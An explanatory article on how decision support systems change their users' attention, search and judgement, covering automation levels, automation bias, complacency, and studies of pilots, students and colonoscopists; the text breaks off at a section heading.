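# How decision support systems change the attention, search and judgement of the people who use them

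## What a decision support system does, and how a change in its user is measured

A decision support system, or decision aid, is a computer system that filters information, diagnoses a situation or recommends an action but leaves the final decision to a person. Pilots, air traffic controllers, doctors, power-plant crews and military commanders use such systems. The operator is the person who uses the aid and is responsible for the decision.

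The computer that monitors an airliner's engines is an example of a decision support system. It combines sensor readings of heat, pressure and vibration from each engine, displays a message that the right engine is on fire, and advises the crew to shut it down. The crew still have the raw information from the gauges and warning lights, so they could judge without the computer, and they can compare its message with the gauges before they act. Researchers call that comparison cross-checking. Airlines install such a computer because it should detect a fire sooner than two people scanning dozens of instruments. Since the 1990s psychologists and engineers have also asked whether crews who have one keep watching the gauges, how far they look for other evidence once a message appears, and how they interpret a gauge reading that conflicts with it.

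Engineers have an older name for the wider arrangement, human supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, define it as the human work of initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes in systems that otherwise run automatically. Their report came from a two-day workshop held by the US National Research Council in 1983. In the strict sense, the computer closes a control loop. It reads sensors, moves valves or rudders and reads the sensors again, while people set the starting conditions and intervene now and then. A looser sense covers computers that combine and transform data for display and work out detailed control actions from an operator's commands. The engine-fire computer fits this looser sense because it processes data for display.

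In supervisory control, a computer stands between the operator and the process, and Sheridan and Hennessy compare it to a knowledgeable member of staff. The comparison is apt, and it also shows the difficulty, because an operator who works through a staff member learns about the process largely from that person. The workshop's participants noted that supervisory control reduces manual work but still depends on human decisions and is vulnerable to errors in them. They admitted they knew little about how such errors arise, while government and industry were already buying the systems.

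### Levels and stages of automation

The word "automated" is too broad to distinguish between these machines. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed a scale of ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Later researchers mostly use the wording from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). That version is outlined below.

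1. The computer offers no help, and the person makes every decision and takes every action.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts and always informs the person afterwards.
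8. The computer acts and informs the person only on request.
9. The computer acts and informs the person only if its own program calls for it.
10. The computer decides everything and acts alone.

Decision support covers levels 2 to 6. Level 6 is a borderline case because the person can still veto the decision, but silence counts as consent. From level 7 upwards, the person learns of the decision after the system has acted.

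The scale describes only choosing and acting, but an aid can shape a decision well before anyone has a list of options. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore separate four stages at which a machine can help: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the cockpit, these would be collecting the engine readings, concluding from them that there is a fire, deciding to shut down the engine, and cutting the fuel. Each stage can have its own level of automation, so a system can automate the analysis almost entirely and leave the pilot to shut down the engine by hand.

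The table places four common kinds of aid on both schemes, with an imaginary version of each for the engine fire.

| Aid | What it does in the cockpit | Stage | Level for the choice of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Hides engine readings within normal limits and displays the rest | Acquiring information | 1 |
| Ranked list | Lists the possible responses, most advisable at the top | Choosing an action | 2 if the list is complete, 3 if it is cut to a few |
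| Single recommendation | Advises a shutdown of the right engine | Choosing an action | 4, or 5 if the computer performs the shutdown once the pilot approves |
| Action unless vetoed | Announces a shutdown and performs it after ten seconds unless the pilot cancels | Choosing an action and carrying it out | 6 |

A system at a low level can still have a large influence on its user. The filter is at level 1 because it proposes nothing, yet a pilot who never sees a reading cannot use it to dispute a diagnosis later. A single recommendation at level 4 may leave every gauge in view. The scale also doesn't distinguish an unordered list from a ranked one, although a ranking is already advice about where to start. If the pilot is too busy to respond, the engine keeps running at level 4, but at level 6 the system shuts it down.

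### The assumption that an aid only takes work away

Designers have usually justified decision support systems by dividing the job between people and machines. They list what each does better, assign the tasks accordingly, and expect the person's remaining work to stay the same. Such lists go back to the psychologist Paul Fitts and a 1951 report on air traffic control. Engineers call them MABA-MABA lists, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

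Dekker and Woods (2002) argue in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra* that counting up who does what cannot work as a method, because automation changes the kind of work people do as well as the amount, and people have to adjust their skills and habits to it. Human-factors researchers call the belief that automation changes only the amount of work the substitution myth. *Detecting Occurrences of the “Substitution Myth”*, a paper on systems engineering, explains the name by pointing out that when work moves from a person to a machine, someone has to check that the machine is doing it properly, which is a task nobody had before.

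A cockpit crew without a fire-detection computer scan the gauges to find fires. A crew with one must read its messages, decide how much to trust them, remember which faults it cannot detect, and notice if one of its sensors has failed. They look at the same gauges, but now to check a computer that is usually right, which is much duller than looking for fires.

This is an argument about design, and it is not enough to predict which way people will change, or by how much. Experiments have measured both, and they show shifts in attention, search and judgement that the division-of-labour view did not predict. The objection also applies to the ten-level scale, which describes who does what. Parasuraman and colleagues accept that automation changes human activity and does not merely supplant it, so they want designers to judge a proposed level first by its consequences for human performance. Used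 this way, the scale describes an aid before anyone tests it, but does not predict the result of the test.

### Automation bias, complacency and two kinds of error

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka named one of these changes "automation bias" in a 1996 book chapter, *Human Decision Makers and Automated Decision Aids*. It is the tendency to let an aid's output replace one's own search for evidence and weighing of it. They treated it as a mental shortcut, like other rules of thumb that save people effort. The shortcut usually works because most aids are accurate, but it fails when the aid does.

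Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not report it, as when an engine catches fire, the computer gives no warning, and the crew overlook a rising temperature gauge. A commission error is following an aid's wrong advice although correct contrary information was available, as when the computer reports a fire in a healthy engine and the crew shut it down despite normal gauge readings. If every gauge had failed along with the computer, the crew would have made a mistake without showing any bias, because they had no better information.

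Complacency, a related term, means monitoring an automated function less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant. Reliability here is the share of cases in which the aid's output is correct. Someone who seldom checks a nearly perfect machine that guards against a trivial fault is not complacent. A researcher who calls an operator complacent therefore has to say how much checking would have been enough.

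In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley define misuse as overreliance on automation, which can lead to monitoring failures or decision biases. Complacency is a monitoring failure and automation bias is a decision bias, although a single omission error can involve both. The influences on monitoring they list include workload, the machine's reliability and consistency, and how conspicuously it displays its state.

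Their scheme also covers the opposite fault, disuse, in which people neglect an aid that would have helped them. False alarms are a common cause. Suppose, with invented figures, that an engine catches fire on one flight in 100,000, and that a detector catches every fire but also gives a false alarm on one flight in 10,000. Crews would get about ten false alarms for every real one, and they might well learn to ignore the detector even though it is rarely wrong. Designers cause this problem when they set the alarm's threshold without considering how rare the event is. Parasuraman and Riley use the term "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the people around it, so that the operator is left with whatever tasks weren't automated.

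Most of the aids in the early research were rule-based programs that compared readings with fixed limits. Researchers have since applied the same terms to machine learning. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses them for AI systems and treats users' misunderstanding of what a system can do as a significant contributor to harm. It also compares the design philosophies of Airbus and Boeing, and concludes that an interface can contribute to automation bias even among users as highly trained as pilots.

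In her 2004 conference paper *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems*, Mary Cummings wrote that once people accept a computer's solution as correct, they tend to disregard contradictory information or not search for it, and that time-critical work can make this worse. She concluded that a high level of automation often suits tasks that need no flexibility, on systems that rarely fail. She considered it unsuitable for air traffic control and military command because their constraints keep changing and no decision aid for them is perfectly reliable.

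Her statement combines two failures that an experimenter needs to distinguish. One person never looks for the contrary gauge reading, while another sees it but discounts it and follows the computer. Displaying the gauge next to the message might help the first person and do nothing for the second.

### Comparing people with and without the aid

Researchers cannot detect automation bias from a single decision. A pilot who shuts down a healthy engine after a false message may have trusted the message too much, or she may have misread the gauges as she would have without it. The basic method is therefore to compare people who have the aid with people who do not. Researchers give both groups the same events and the same raw information, and arrange for the aid to be wrong on some of the events. They then tally results separately for the events where the aid is right and those where it is wrong.

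Invented numbers show why the separate count matters. Suppose 100 events, with an aid that is right on 90 of them.

| Errors | Aid right (90 events) | Aid wrong (10 events) | All 100 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without the aid | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| People with the aid | 9 | 6 | 15 |

The last column shows that the aid cuts errors by a quarter overall. This net figure combines nine errors removed with four added, so it hides a threefold increase in errors on the events where the aid fails.

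The balance depends on reliability. Write r for the aid's reliability, a for the error rate of aided people when the aid is right, b for their error rate when it is wrong, and u for the error rate of people without it. The overall error rate with the aid is then

r × a + (1 − r) × b

and the aid breaks even with no aid at all when r = (b − u) / (b − a). In the example a is 10%, b is 60% and u is 20%, so the aid does net harm once its reliability drops below 80%. The formula holds a and b fixed, however, and real operators would probably grow warier of an aid that failed one time in five. It also counts every error alike, while a needless shutdown and an undetected fire have very different costs. Researchers who want to know about costs have to count omission and commission errors separately as well.

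The unaided group must face the same events on which the aid fails, not just similar ones. Aids tend to fail on hard cases, such as a slow fire that barely moves the gauges, and people without an aid often miss those too. If unaided crews also missed six of the ten, the aid would have done no damage there. An aided error rate, however high, is weak evidence of bias without that baseline.

Error counts don't show where a decision went wrong, so researchers also study how it was made. They track eye movements to see whether a pilot looked at the gauge, log which pages of data an operator opened before answering, or ask people afterwards what they remember seeing and how sure they were.

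Investigators must also choose a setting, and Sheridan and Hennessy describe the trade-offs. Real operations are realistic but give the investigator no control over events. A high-fidelity simulator lets the investigator cause malfunctions, but the equipment and training are expensive. Simplified laboratory tasks are cheaper but may leave out the condition that matters.

These changes are harder to measure when the aid rarely fails. A good aid might fail once in thousands of hours, but a simulator session lasts an afternoon. Experimenters can schedule many failures, which teaches participants to be suspicious, or one near the end, which yields a single observation per person. Sheridan and Hennessy consider experienced subjects essential for such research, but few airline pilots and controllers are available.

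## Attention: people watch the instruments less when an aid watches them too

A pilot with gauges and a computer that monitors them has two chances to notice a fault. If she kept checking the gauges as often as before, the computer could only add to the faults she caught. *Automation*, Skitka's report on research for NASA's Ames Research Center, describes a test of whether people do keep checking, in which people with and without an aid were given the same events.

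### The NASA simulator study

Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights alone on a desktop computer. Each flight lasted 8 minutes 20 seconds. The screen was divided into quarters. In the first, the student used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving circle, the task that needed the most constant attention. The second showed a map on which the aircraft passed red and blue waypoints, and the student had to press a button of the matching colour at each one. The third showed gauges. When a gauge went into its red zone, the student had to press that gauge's button, or a reset button if three went red together. A gauge that got no response returned to normal after ten seconds.

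The last quarter was for the aid, which only half the students had. The aid was a program without machine learning that was meant to announce each event and recommend what to do. Of the 100 events over the eight flights, it handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted on another six. The experimenters warned the aided students that the aid could fail in both ways, and told them that the gauges and map were always right.

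On the six unannounced events, both groups had to rely on their own watching. Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six, while students with it missed 2.44. Skitka counted an event as missed only if the student pressed nothing, not if they pressed the wrong button, so the misses were probably events that students never noticed.

Aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Inattention is a less certain explanation for this result, because button presses cannot show whether these students ignored the gauge or read it and believed the aid anyway.

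Skitka's text contains an arithmetic error in the main result. It gives the aided students' accuracy on the unannounced events as 65%, but they missed an average of 2.44 of the six events and so caught 3.56, which is 59%. Their overall score of 88.67 correct out of 100 is also consistent only with 59%. The 97% given for the unaided group matches that group's mean.

### What the aid gained and what it cost

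Skitka's averages are detailed enough to separate the errors the aid removed from the ones it added.

| Events | Number | Correct with the aid | Correct without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid correct | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
| Aid silent | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 | −2.26 |
| Aid wrong | 6 | 2.08 | 6.00 | −3.92 |
| All | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

With the aid, students gave about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events and about six fewer on the 12 faulty ones, a net gain of about five.

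The 6.00 in the third row is an inference. Skitka gives no separate score for unaided students on those events, because people who receive no directive cannot follow a wrong one. Her total for the unaided group adds up only if they got credit for all six events (the remaining 0.01 is rounding). The loss of 3.92 is therefore a maximum, and would be smaller if the unaided students made any mistakes on those events.

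A student who obeyed every message and never looked at a gauge would have scored 88. The aided students averaged 88.67, even though the same screen showed instruments that were always right. They responded correctly to almost half of the events where the aid failed, so they were not simply obeying it, but they also got about five of the ordinary events wrong. Overall, their own watching added less than one correct response in a hundred to the score they would have got by obeying every message.

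The same figures show how faulty the aid could become before it stopped being useful. On each ordinary event it added 11.18 / 88, or 0.127 of a correct response. On each faulty event it took away 6.18 / 12, or 0.515. If f is the share of events on which the aid is faulty, gains and losses balance when

0.127 × (1 − f) = 0.515 × f

which gives an f of about 0.20. In the experiment f was 0.12. An aid that failed on more than one event in five would have left these students worse off than no aid at all.

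That threshold, like the earlier break-even formula, assumes that behaviour is fixed and that all errors matter equally. It is also slightly imprecise because of how the events were scored. Unaided students responded correctly to only 82% of the ordinary events but 97% of the six silent ones, although the events were of the same kinds and no message accompanied either. This is probably because any button press counted as a success on the silent events. Scoring all events by the same standard would probably shrink the loss somewhat and raise the threshold.

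Skitka found no significant difference between the groups in tracking, so the aided students do not seem to have spent the attention they saved on the joystick task. They did not find the work any easier either.

### How reliable service draws attention away

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed in their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, that complacency and automation bias result from the same shift in attention.

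In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, an operator has more to watch than she can watch at once. Her readiness to rely on the aid, which they call her complacency potential, depends on how reliable and consistent the aid is, how much of the job it does, how busy she is, and her attitude to technology. This readiness does no harm until other work competes for her attention. She then gives less attention to the instruments that the aid also monitors, because that seems safest. She may look at them less often, or look at them without registering what they display.

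If an aid is right 99 times in 100, an operator who skips the gauge will 99 times get the same result as a colleague who checks it, and will have more time for everything else. Each time skipping the gauge does no harm, it encourages the operator to skip it again. Psychologists call this feedback loop learned carelessness.

The loop continues until the aid fails. If the aid stays silent, the operator may miss the fault, and if its advice is wrong, she may follow it. She will trust the aid less and return to the gauges, at least for a while, but only if she discovers the failure. When a student in Skitka's simulator missed a red gauge, the gauge returned to normal and nothing showed the student that it had been red.

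Parasuraman had tested part of this account earlier with Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Their volunteers flew a simulator in 30-minute sessions, tracking a target and managing fuel by hand while a rule-based system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The volunteers had to deal with any fault the system failed to correct. The system's reliability stayed at either 87.5% or 56.25% for some volunteers and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others.

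After about 20 minutes, volunteers whose system had constant reliability were detecting far fewer of its failures than volunteers whose system varied in reliability. The changes in reliability seem to have kept people watching. Average reliability cannot explain the gap, because the varying system averaged about 72%, between the two constant values.

This result supports the model's prediction that consistent service draws attention away, but it complicates the model's claim about an uneventful record. Volunteers whose system failed to correct almost half the faults also missed many failures. They may have grown used to a steady rate of failure and stopped examining it. If so, predictable poor service can lead to complacency, as can reinforcement by good service.

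### How much watching would have been enough

None of these experiments established how much monitoring was warranted, so none of them strictly demonstrated complacency. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made this objection in *Attention and Complacency* (2000), arguing that a missed failure shows only that the operator was not looking at that moment. Nobody can look at everything all the time, so even an optimal monitor will miss some failures. The proper test is to work out how often an optimal monitor would have looked, and then check whether the person looked less often.

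A small invented example shows how misleading a detection score can be. Suppose an automated pump fails once an hour on average, and each failure lasts until the operator notices it. Every look at the pump's gauge costs her one point because it takes her away from other work. Every second of unnoticed failure costs two points. If she looks every T seconds, she makes 3,600 / T looks an hour and notices a failure T / 2 seconds late on average. Her expected cost per hour is therefore

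3,600 / T + T

which is lowest when T is 60.

| Interval between looks | Hourly cost of looking | Hourly cost of delay | Total | Failures unnoticed after 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 180 | 20 | 200 | 50% |
| 60 seconds | 60 | 60 | 120 | 83% |
| 180 seconds | 20 | 180 | 200 | 94% |

If an experimenter gave people ten seconds to respond, the optimal monitor would miss five failures in six, and the experimenter might well call her complacent. But only the operator who looks every three minutes is complacent. The operator who looks every 20 seconds detects the most failures, but she wastes so much effort checking a fairly dependable pump that she does no better overall than the complacent one.

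The objection applies to Skitka's study. Unaided students had to find an event about every 40 seconds, while aided students received a message for most events and had to find an unannounced one only about every 11 minutes. An optimal monitor would look at the gauges less often with the aid, so at least some of the 2.44 misses could result from a sensible policy.

There are two reasons to doubt that all the misses came from a sensible shift of attention. If students had moved their attention sensibly, their tracking should have improved, and it did not. Their errors after wrong directives are even harder to explain this way, because the directive itself signalled when to look, and a student needed only one glance at a gauge she knew was accurate. Neither argument replaces the measurement that Moray and Inagaki wanted, a record of where people looked compared with a calculated optimum. Skitka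 and the 1993 team recorded button presses, so they showed that aided people miss more, but not that they look less than they should.

### Whether the effect needs several tasks at once

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh ran a second experiment in which volunteers only watched the automated engine system, with no tracking or fuel management to do. They detected its failures very efficiently, whether its reliability was constant or varied. From this and similar results, human-factors researchers concluded that complacency appears only when people must also attend to other tasks. This agrees with the model, in which an operator neglects the gauges because she needs the time for other work.

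Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, disputed the rule that people fail to check an aid only when they have several tasks at once. They searched the literature from 1983 to 2015 and kept 40 studies, six of them from health care, in which people made errors with an automated aid although they could have checked it and done the task by hand. Some of those errors came from people who had a single task, usually diagnosis, not monitoring, and for whom checking the aid took a good deal of mental work. Lyell and Coiera use the term verification complexity for how hard it is to check an aid. They suggest that the errors depend on total mental load, and that doing several tasks at once is just one way to raise it.

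The two sides partly describe different behaviour. A person who has only one automated gauge to watch can check it easily, so she keeps looking. A doctor with one difficult diagnosis also has no other task, but to check the aid she must work through the case again. People may therefore neglect simple gauges only when they have other tasks, even if automation bias in general can occur without them.

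One experiment casts doubt on Lyell and Coiera's explanation that mental load causes automation bias. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested software that alerts prescribers to dangerous prescriptions, and found both omission and commission errors. If mental load were the cause, more complex tasks and interruptions should have made these errors more common, but neither did. The review's evidence is also weaker than its 40 studies suggest, because few of them tested whether people with the aid did significantly worse than a control group. The claim that automation bias always needs several tasks looks wrong, but what causes it in single tasks is still unclear.

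### Eastern Air Lines Flight 401

Writers on automation often illustrate complacency with a crash in which the crew clearly had a competing task. On the night of 29 December 1972, an Eastern Air Lines TriStar was approaching Miami when the light that confirms the nose wheel is locked failed to come on. The crew climbed to 2,000 feet, set the autopilot to hold that altitude, and turned their attention to the light. One of them, probably the captain, then seems to have pushed the control column hard enough to release the altitude hold. The aircraft began a slow descent over the dark Everglades. A chime sounded when it was 250 feet below its assigned altitude, but nobody reacted. The aircraft struck the swamp, and 101 of the 176 people on board died.

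The US National Transportation Safety Board attributed the crash to the crew's failure to monitor the flight instruments during the last four minutes, and said their preoccupation with the light had distracted them. But the crash is a poor example of automation bias. An autopilot holding altitude controls the aircraft without offering advice or a diagnosis, so it is not a decision aid, and the crew had no recommendation to accept or reject. The crash is also an awkward example of an omission error. Nothing conspicuous signalled that the altitude hold had released, but the chime did sound when the aircraft lost altitude, and the crew missed that too.

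Complacency explains the crash better than optimal monitoring does. Altitude hold was an automated function, the lives of everyone on board were at stake, and an altimeter takes a second to read. Leaving it unread for minutes at 2,000 feet at night could not plausibly have been optimal. We cannot tell from the crash how much the autopilot contributed. A pilot flying by hand would have had to keep attending to altitude, which makes the same lapse less likely, but crews have also become absorbed in minor faults when automation played no part. Because this is one flight with no comparison group, it illustrates the model but adds little evidence for it.

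### Colonoscopists who worked without AI after using it

Laboratory sessions last an hour or two, too short to show whether using an aid for months changes how people watch when it is switched off. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for such a change in Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. The AI aid marked suspected growths on the screen as the camera passed them.

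Four centres introduced the aid at the end of 2021 in a trial that switched it on or off by date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre to allow for the time doctors needed to get used to the aid. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience.

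Before the aid arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without it, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The difference of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted when the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. However, the number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

On the AI days of the later period, the detection rate was 25.3%. AI appears to help if this is compared with the 22.4% on days without AI in the same months, but it appears to do harm if the comparison is with the 28.4% from before its introduction, although that second difference was not statistically significant. If using an aid lowers people's unaided performance, a trial whose control group also uses the aid on other days will overstate its benefit. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this may have happened in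 earlier randomised trials of AI colonoscopy.

The study did not assign doctors or patients to the two periods at random, and other things besides the AI changed between them. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Heavier workloads could have tired or hurried the doctors, as Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*. The fall in detection rates was also uneven. The rate for five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell by 2.9 points, which could be due to chance. Rates fell most at the centres where they were highest at the start, and Budzyń and colleagues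 accept that these centres may have had unusually good months and then returned to normal.

The researchers also did not measure attention. They had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when most of the inspection takes place. They suspect that doctors who are used to prompts become less focused without them, and cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was on. Osmani doubted that doctors with decades of practice could lose a skill in three months, and thought a change of habit might be the cause. A change of habit would fit the attentional model better than a loss of skill, because a doctor who has learned to wait for a marker could still recognise an adenoma once she looked at it.

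Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) gave a more benign interpretation in a letter to the journal. They suggested that doctors who leave detection partly to a machine may practise it less and turn their attention to other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They thought this would become dangerous only if the clinic did nothing to maintain the skills doctors need when the machine is off or wrong. Replying to the letters in print, the researchers who ran the study called their work hypothesis-generating and asked for controlled trials.

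Other studies have not found the same decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a prospective trial with 13 doctors and 5,013 examinations, found no significant change in unaided polyp detection after AI use among either experienced or inexperienced doctors. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 editorial, describes a three-year, single-centre study by Okumura and colleagues that compared more than 4,700 matched examinations. Unaided detection did not fall, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. The editorial contrasts this with the Polish decline, which it wrongly says occurred mainly among less experienced doctors. All 19 doctors in the Polish study were veterans. Okumura's team included developers of the AI system, so their result also needs independent confirmation, but three years is a much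 better test of lasting change than three months.

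## Search: people stop looking once the aid has given an answer

When a display shows a fire warning for the right engine, the pilot no longer has to notice that something is wrong, but she still has to search to find out whether the warning is true and what to do about it. She can think of alternatives, such as a faulty sensor instead of a fire, or reduced thrust instead of a shutdown. She can check the raw readings, which may mean calling up another page on the display. She can also look for evidence against the warning by working out which gauge would read differently if the engine were healthy and checking it.

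An early answer can cut each of these short. With one explanation already on the screen, she has less reason to think of another. She may think checking the readings is redundant because the computer has already used them. If she does open the gauges to confirm a fire, she may stop at the first reading that fits, even if a healthy engine could also produce it. To observe these effects, researchers need a task that records how people search.

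### The flight-planning study

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots a computer for changing an airliner's route in flight. One screen had a map on which the pilot could display storms, fronts and winds, current or forecast for an hour ahead. The other screen showed altitudes, fuel, arrival times and turbulence for up to four routes. The pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, talked aloud as they worked.

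The researchers built three versions of the system and randomly assigned ten pilots to each. In every version, a pilot could sketch a route by clicking on navigation points, and the computer filled in the fuel, times and best altitudes. The sketching-only version did nothing more. In the on-request version, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them. As soon as the automatic version detected a problem with the original plan, it displayed the shortest route with no forecast turbulence or rain, without being asked. The software used conventional optimisation, not machine learning. The on-request and automatic versions are both at level 4 of the ten-level scale when they suggest a route, as the scale ignores when the pilot sees the suggestion.

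Every pilot worked through the same four cases in the same order. The third was designed so that the computer would suggest a poor route. An aircraft had just left Cheyenne for San Antonio, and thunderstorms were scattered over a wide area, some too high to fly over. The computer planned as if the forecast were certain, and its automatic route ran east, between two severe storms that could grow and merge, and very close to the forecast position of an intense one. A western route had some turbulence but was clearly better. Layton and colleagues wanted to know whether pilots would use their own knowledge of summer storms to reject the eastern route.

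The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group worked out routes in more than one direction, and how many ended up with the computer's choice. The sketching-only pilots never saw that choice, so their figures are the baseline.

| | Sketching only | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: worked out more than one direction | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 1: chose the computer's route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
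| Case 2: worked out more than one direction | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Case 2: chose the computer's direction | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Case 3: worked out more than one direction | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Case 3: chose the computer's poor route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Case 4: worked out more than one direction | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| Case 4: chose the computer's direction | 5 | 5 | 7 |

In the first two cases, pilots with a suggestion explored less, and it did them no harm. The computer's route in Case 1 was reasonable. In Case 2, four sketching-only pilots flew south into headwinds, so they used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three pilots in that group had never opened the wind display. Seven of the ten on-request pilots hadn't opened it either, but nine of the ten went north. The computer had suggested going north because the shortest route within the limits on turbulence and rain was there, and that route also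 had tailwinds.

In case 3, most pilots who were given an early answer kept looking. Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out an alternative, more than in either other group. Part of that lead may come from how the researchers counted, because these pilots started with one finished route and needed only one more to have compared two directions. Even so, they did look further, and four of them still took the poor route.

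Several of the pilots settled on the computer's eastern route in the same way. After seeing it, they worked out a western route and opened the turbulence display. The display forecast moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the flight, so they rejected the western route and, with no other in mind, went back to the eastern one. In this strategy, which psychologists call elimination by aspects, people drop an option because it fails on one criterion, without weighing it as a whole against the others. One pilot said afterwards that he would have preferred to go west. Although the pilots had generated an alternative and opened raw information, they showed no sign of looking for evidence against the computer's proposal, such as whether the storms beside the eastern route might move or grow.

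### Why drawing a route made pilots think about the forecast

The pilots' behaviour in Case 1 may explain this gap. To draw a detour north of the storm, a pilot had to decide at one waypoint whether to turn early towards the destination or keep going past the storm. He had to enlarge the map to decide, and could then see how close the early turn came to the forecast storm. Six of the ten sketching-only pilots took a wider detour and, judging by their comments aloud, were allowing for the storm to move. Of the 20 pilots who received a suggestion, 18 looked at it on the national map, often without displaying the airways, and decided it was fine.

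Layton and colleagues therefore consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. It describes the result, but a designer can't learn from it what changed in the pilot's work. Pilots who used the sketching tool saw the critical picture while working out a route, whereas pilots given a ready-made route had no reason to open it. The researchers admit that they had not foreseen this effect in Case 1 either, although they had predicted it in general terms.

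Drawing the route by hand did not always prevent a poor choice. One pilot who had only the sketching tool reached the poor eastern route in Case 3 unprompted, by choosing each waypoint separately and never comparing east with west. When the researchers asked him later, he too preferred the western route.

### What the 40% refers to

Cummings, in her 2004 paper on time-critical decision support, says that 40% of the pilots reasoned little or not at all. In the original study by Layton and colleagues, the 40% refers to the four people in the automatic group who accepted the poor route in Case 3. Layton and colleagues say shortly afterwards that pilots who saw a suggestion reasoned less, or not at all, about one topic, the uncertainty of the forecast. They give no percentage for this, and most of the pilots in question had reasoned at some length about turbulence, fuel and alternative routes.

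The four acceptances are also weaker evidence than they seem. One pilot in ten chose the same route without any suggestion, so the suggestion probably accounts for about three of the four. Layton and colleagues give no significance test for the choice of route in Case 3. By Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, a difference at least this large in favour of the sketching-only group would arise by chance about 15% of the time. The order of the cases may also have mattered, because the computer had made two good suggestions before it made a bad one. Case 1 is much better evidence that suggestions influence people. Nine of ten pilots in each group with access to suggestions chose the computer's exact route, against two of ten without, and the differences in final routes were significant at the 0.004 level. But that route was sensible, so the study gives firm evidence that suggestions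 influence pilots, while its evidence of harm comes from only a handful of them.

### Brittleness

Layton and colleagues chose Case 3 because they knew the computer would do badly on it. Designers of real aids often do not know where their aids will do badly. Engineers call an aid brittle if it works well in the conditions its designers foresaw and fails outside them.

Smith et al. (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, trace brittleness to four causes. Designers may fail to anticipate a situation, misjudge how their system will behave in some situations, or make mistakes when they build it. They may also knowingly use an oversimplified model because of cost, time or technical limits, which seems to be how the flight planner came to treat forecasts as facts.

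The usual safeguard is to have a person make the final decision, on the assumption that she is expert enough to catch the computer's mistakes. To test this safeguard, Smith et al. combined the pilots' results with those of 27 airline dispatchers, the ground staff who plan and follow flights, who had used the same three designs. They found that a suggestion made early in a person's work on a problem can affect both how she assesses the situation and how she compares the options. A poor suggestion can strongly sway her towards a poor decision.

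Having people check an aid's suggestions is therefore a weaker safeguard than a designer would estimate from how they perform alone. In Case 3, pilots without a suggestion chose the poor route one time in ten, so a designer might expect them to accept a bad suggestion about as often. When pilots saw the suggestion first, they chose the poor route four times in ten. The numbers are small, but the same reasoning applies whenever an aid's advice changes the search that is supposed to test it.

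Removing the suggestion can also lead to worse plans. One sketching-only pilot in Case 3 flew around the eastern side of the storms and used 24% more fuel than the western route required. In the other three cases, pilots chose acceptable plans with every version, but those without suggestions sometimes chose less efficient ones. Layton and colleagues conclude that "avoid excessive automation" is too simple a rule, because making people do more of the work does not ensure that they explore more or choose well.

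Suggestions can also widen a search. Aerospace America, a magazine for aerospace engineers, describes Flyways, an AI program that learns from historical data and suggests routes to airline dispatchers. It often suggests routes they might not have considered, because people planning a journey tend to stick to familiar ones. When a dispatcher dismisses a suggestion, the program prompts for a reason and uses the answer to improve. A dispatcher who sees an unfamiliar route has at least two routes to compare. An experiment like the 1994 study would have to measure whether she then looks for a third, or for a weakness in the new one.

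### An emergency planner with the damage the wrong way round

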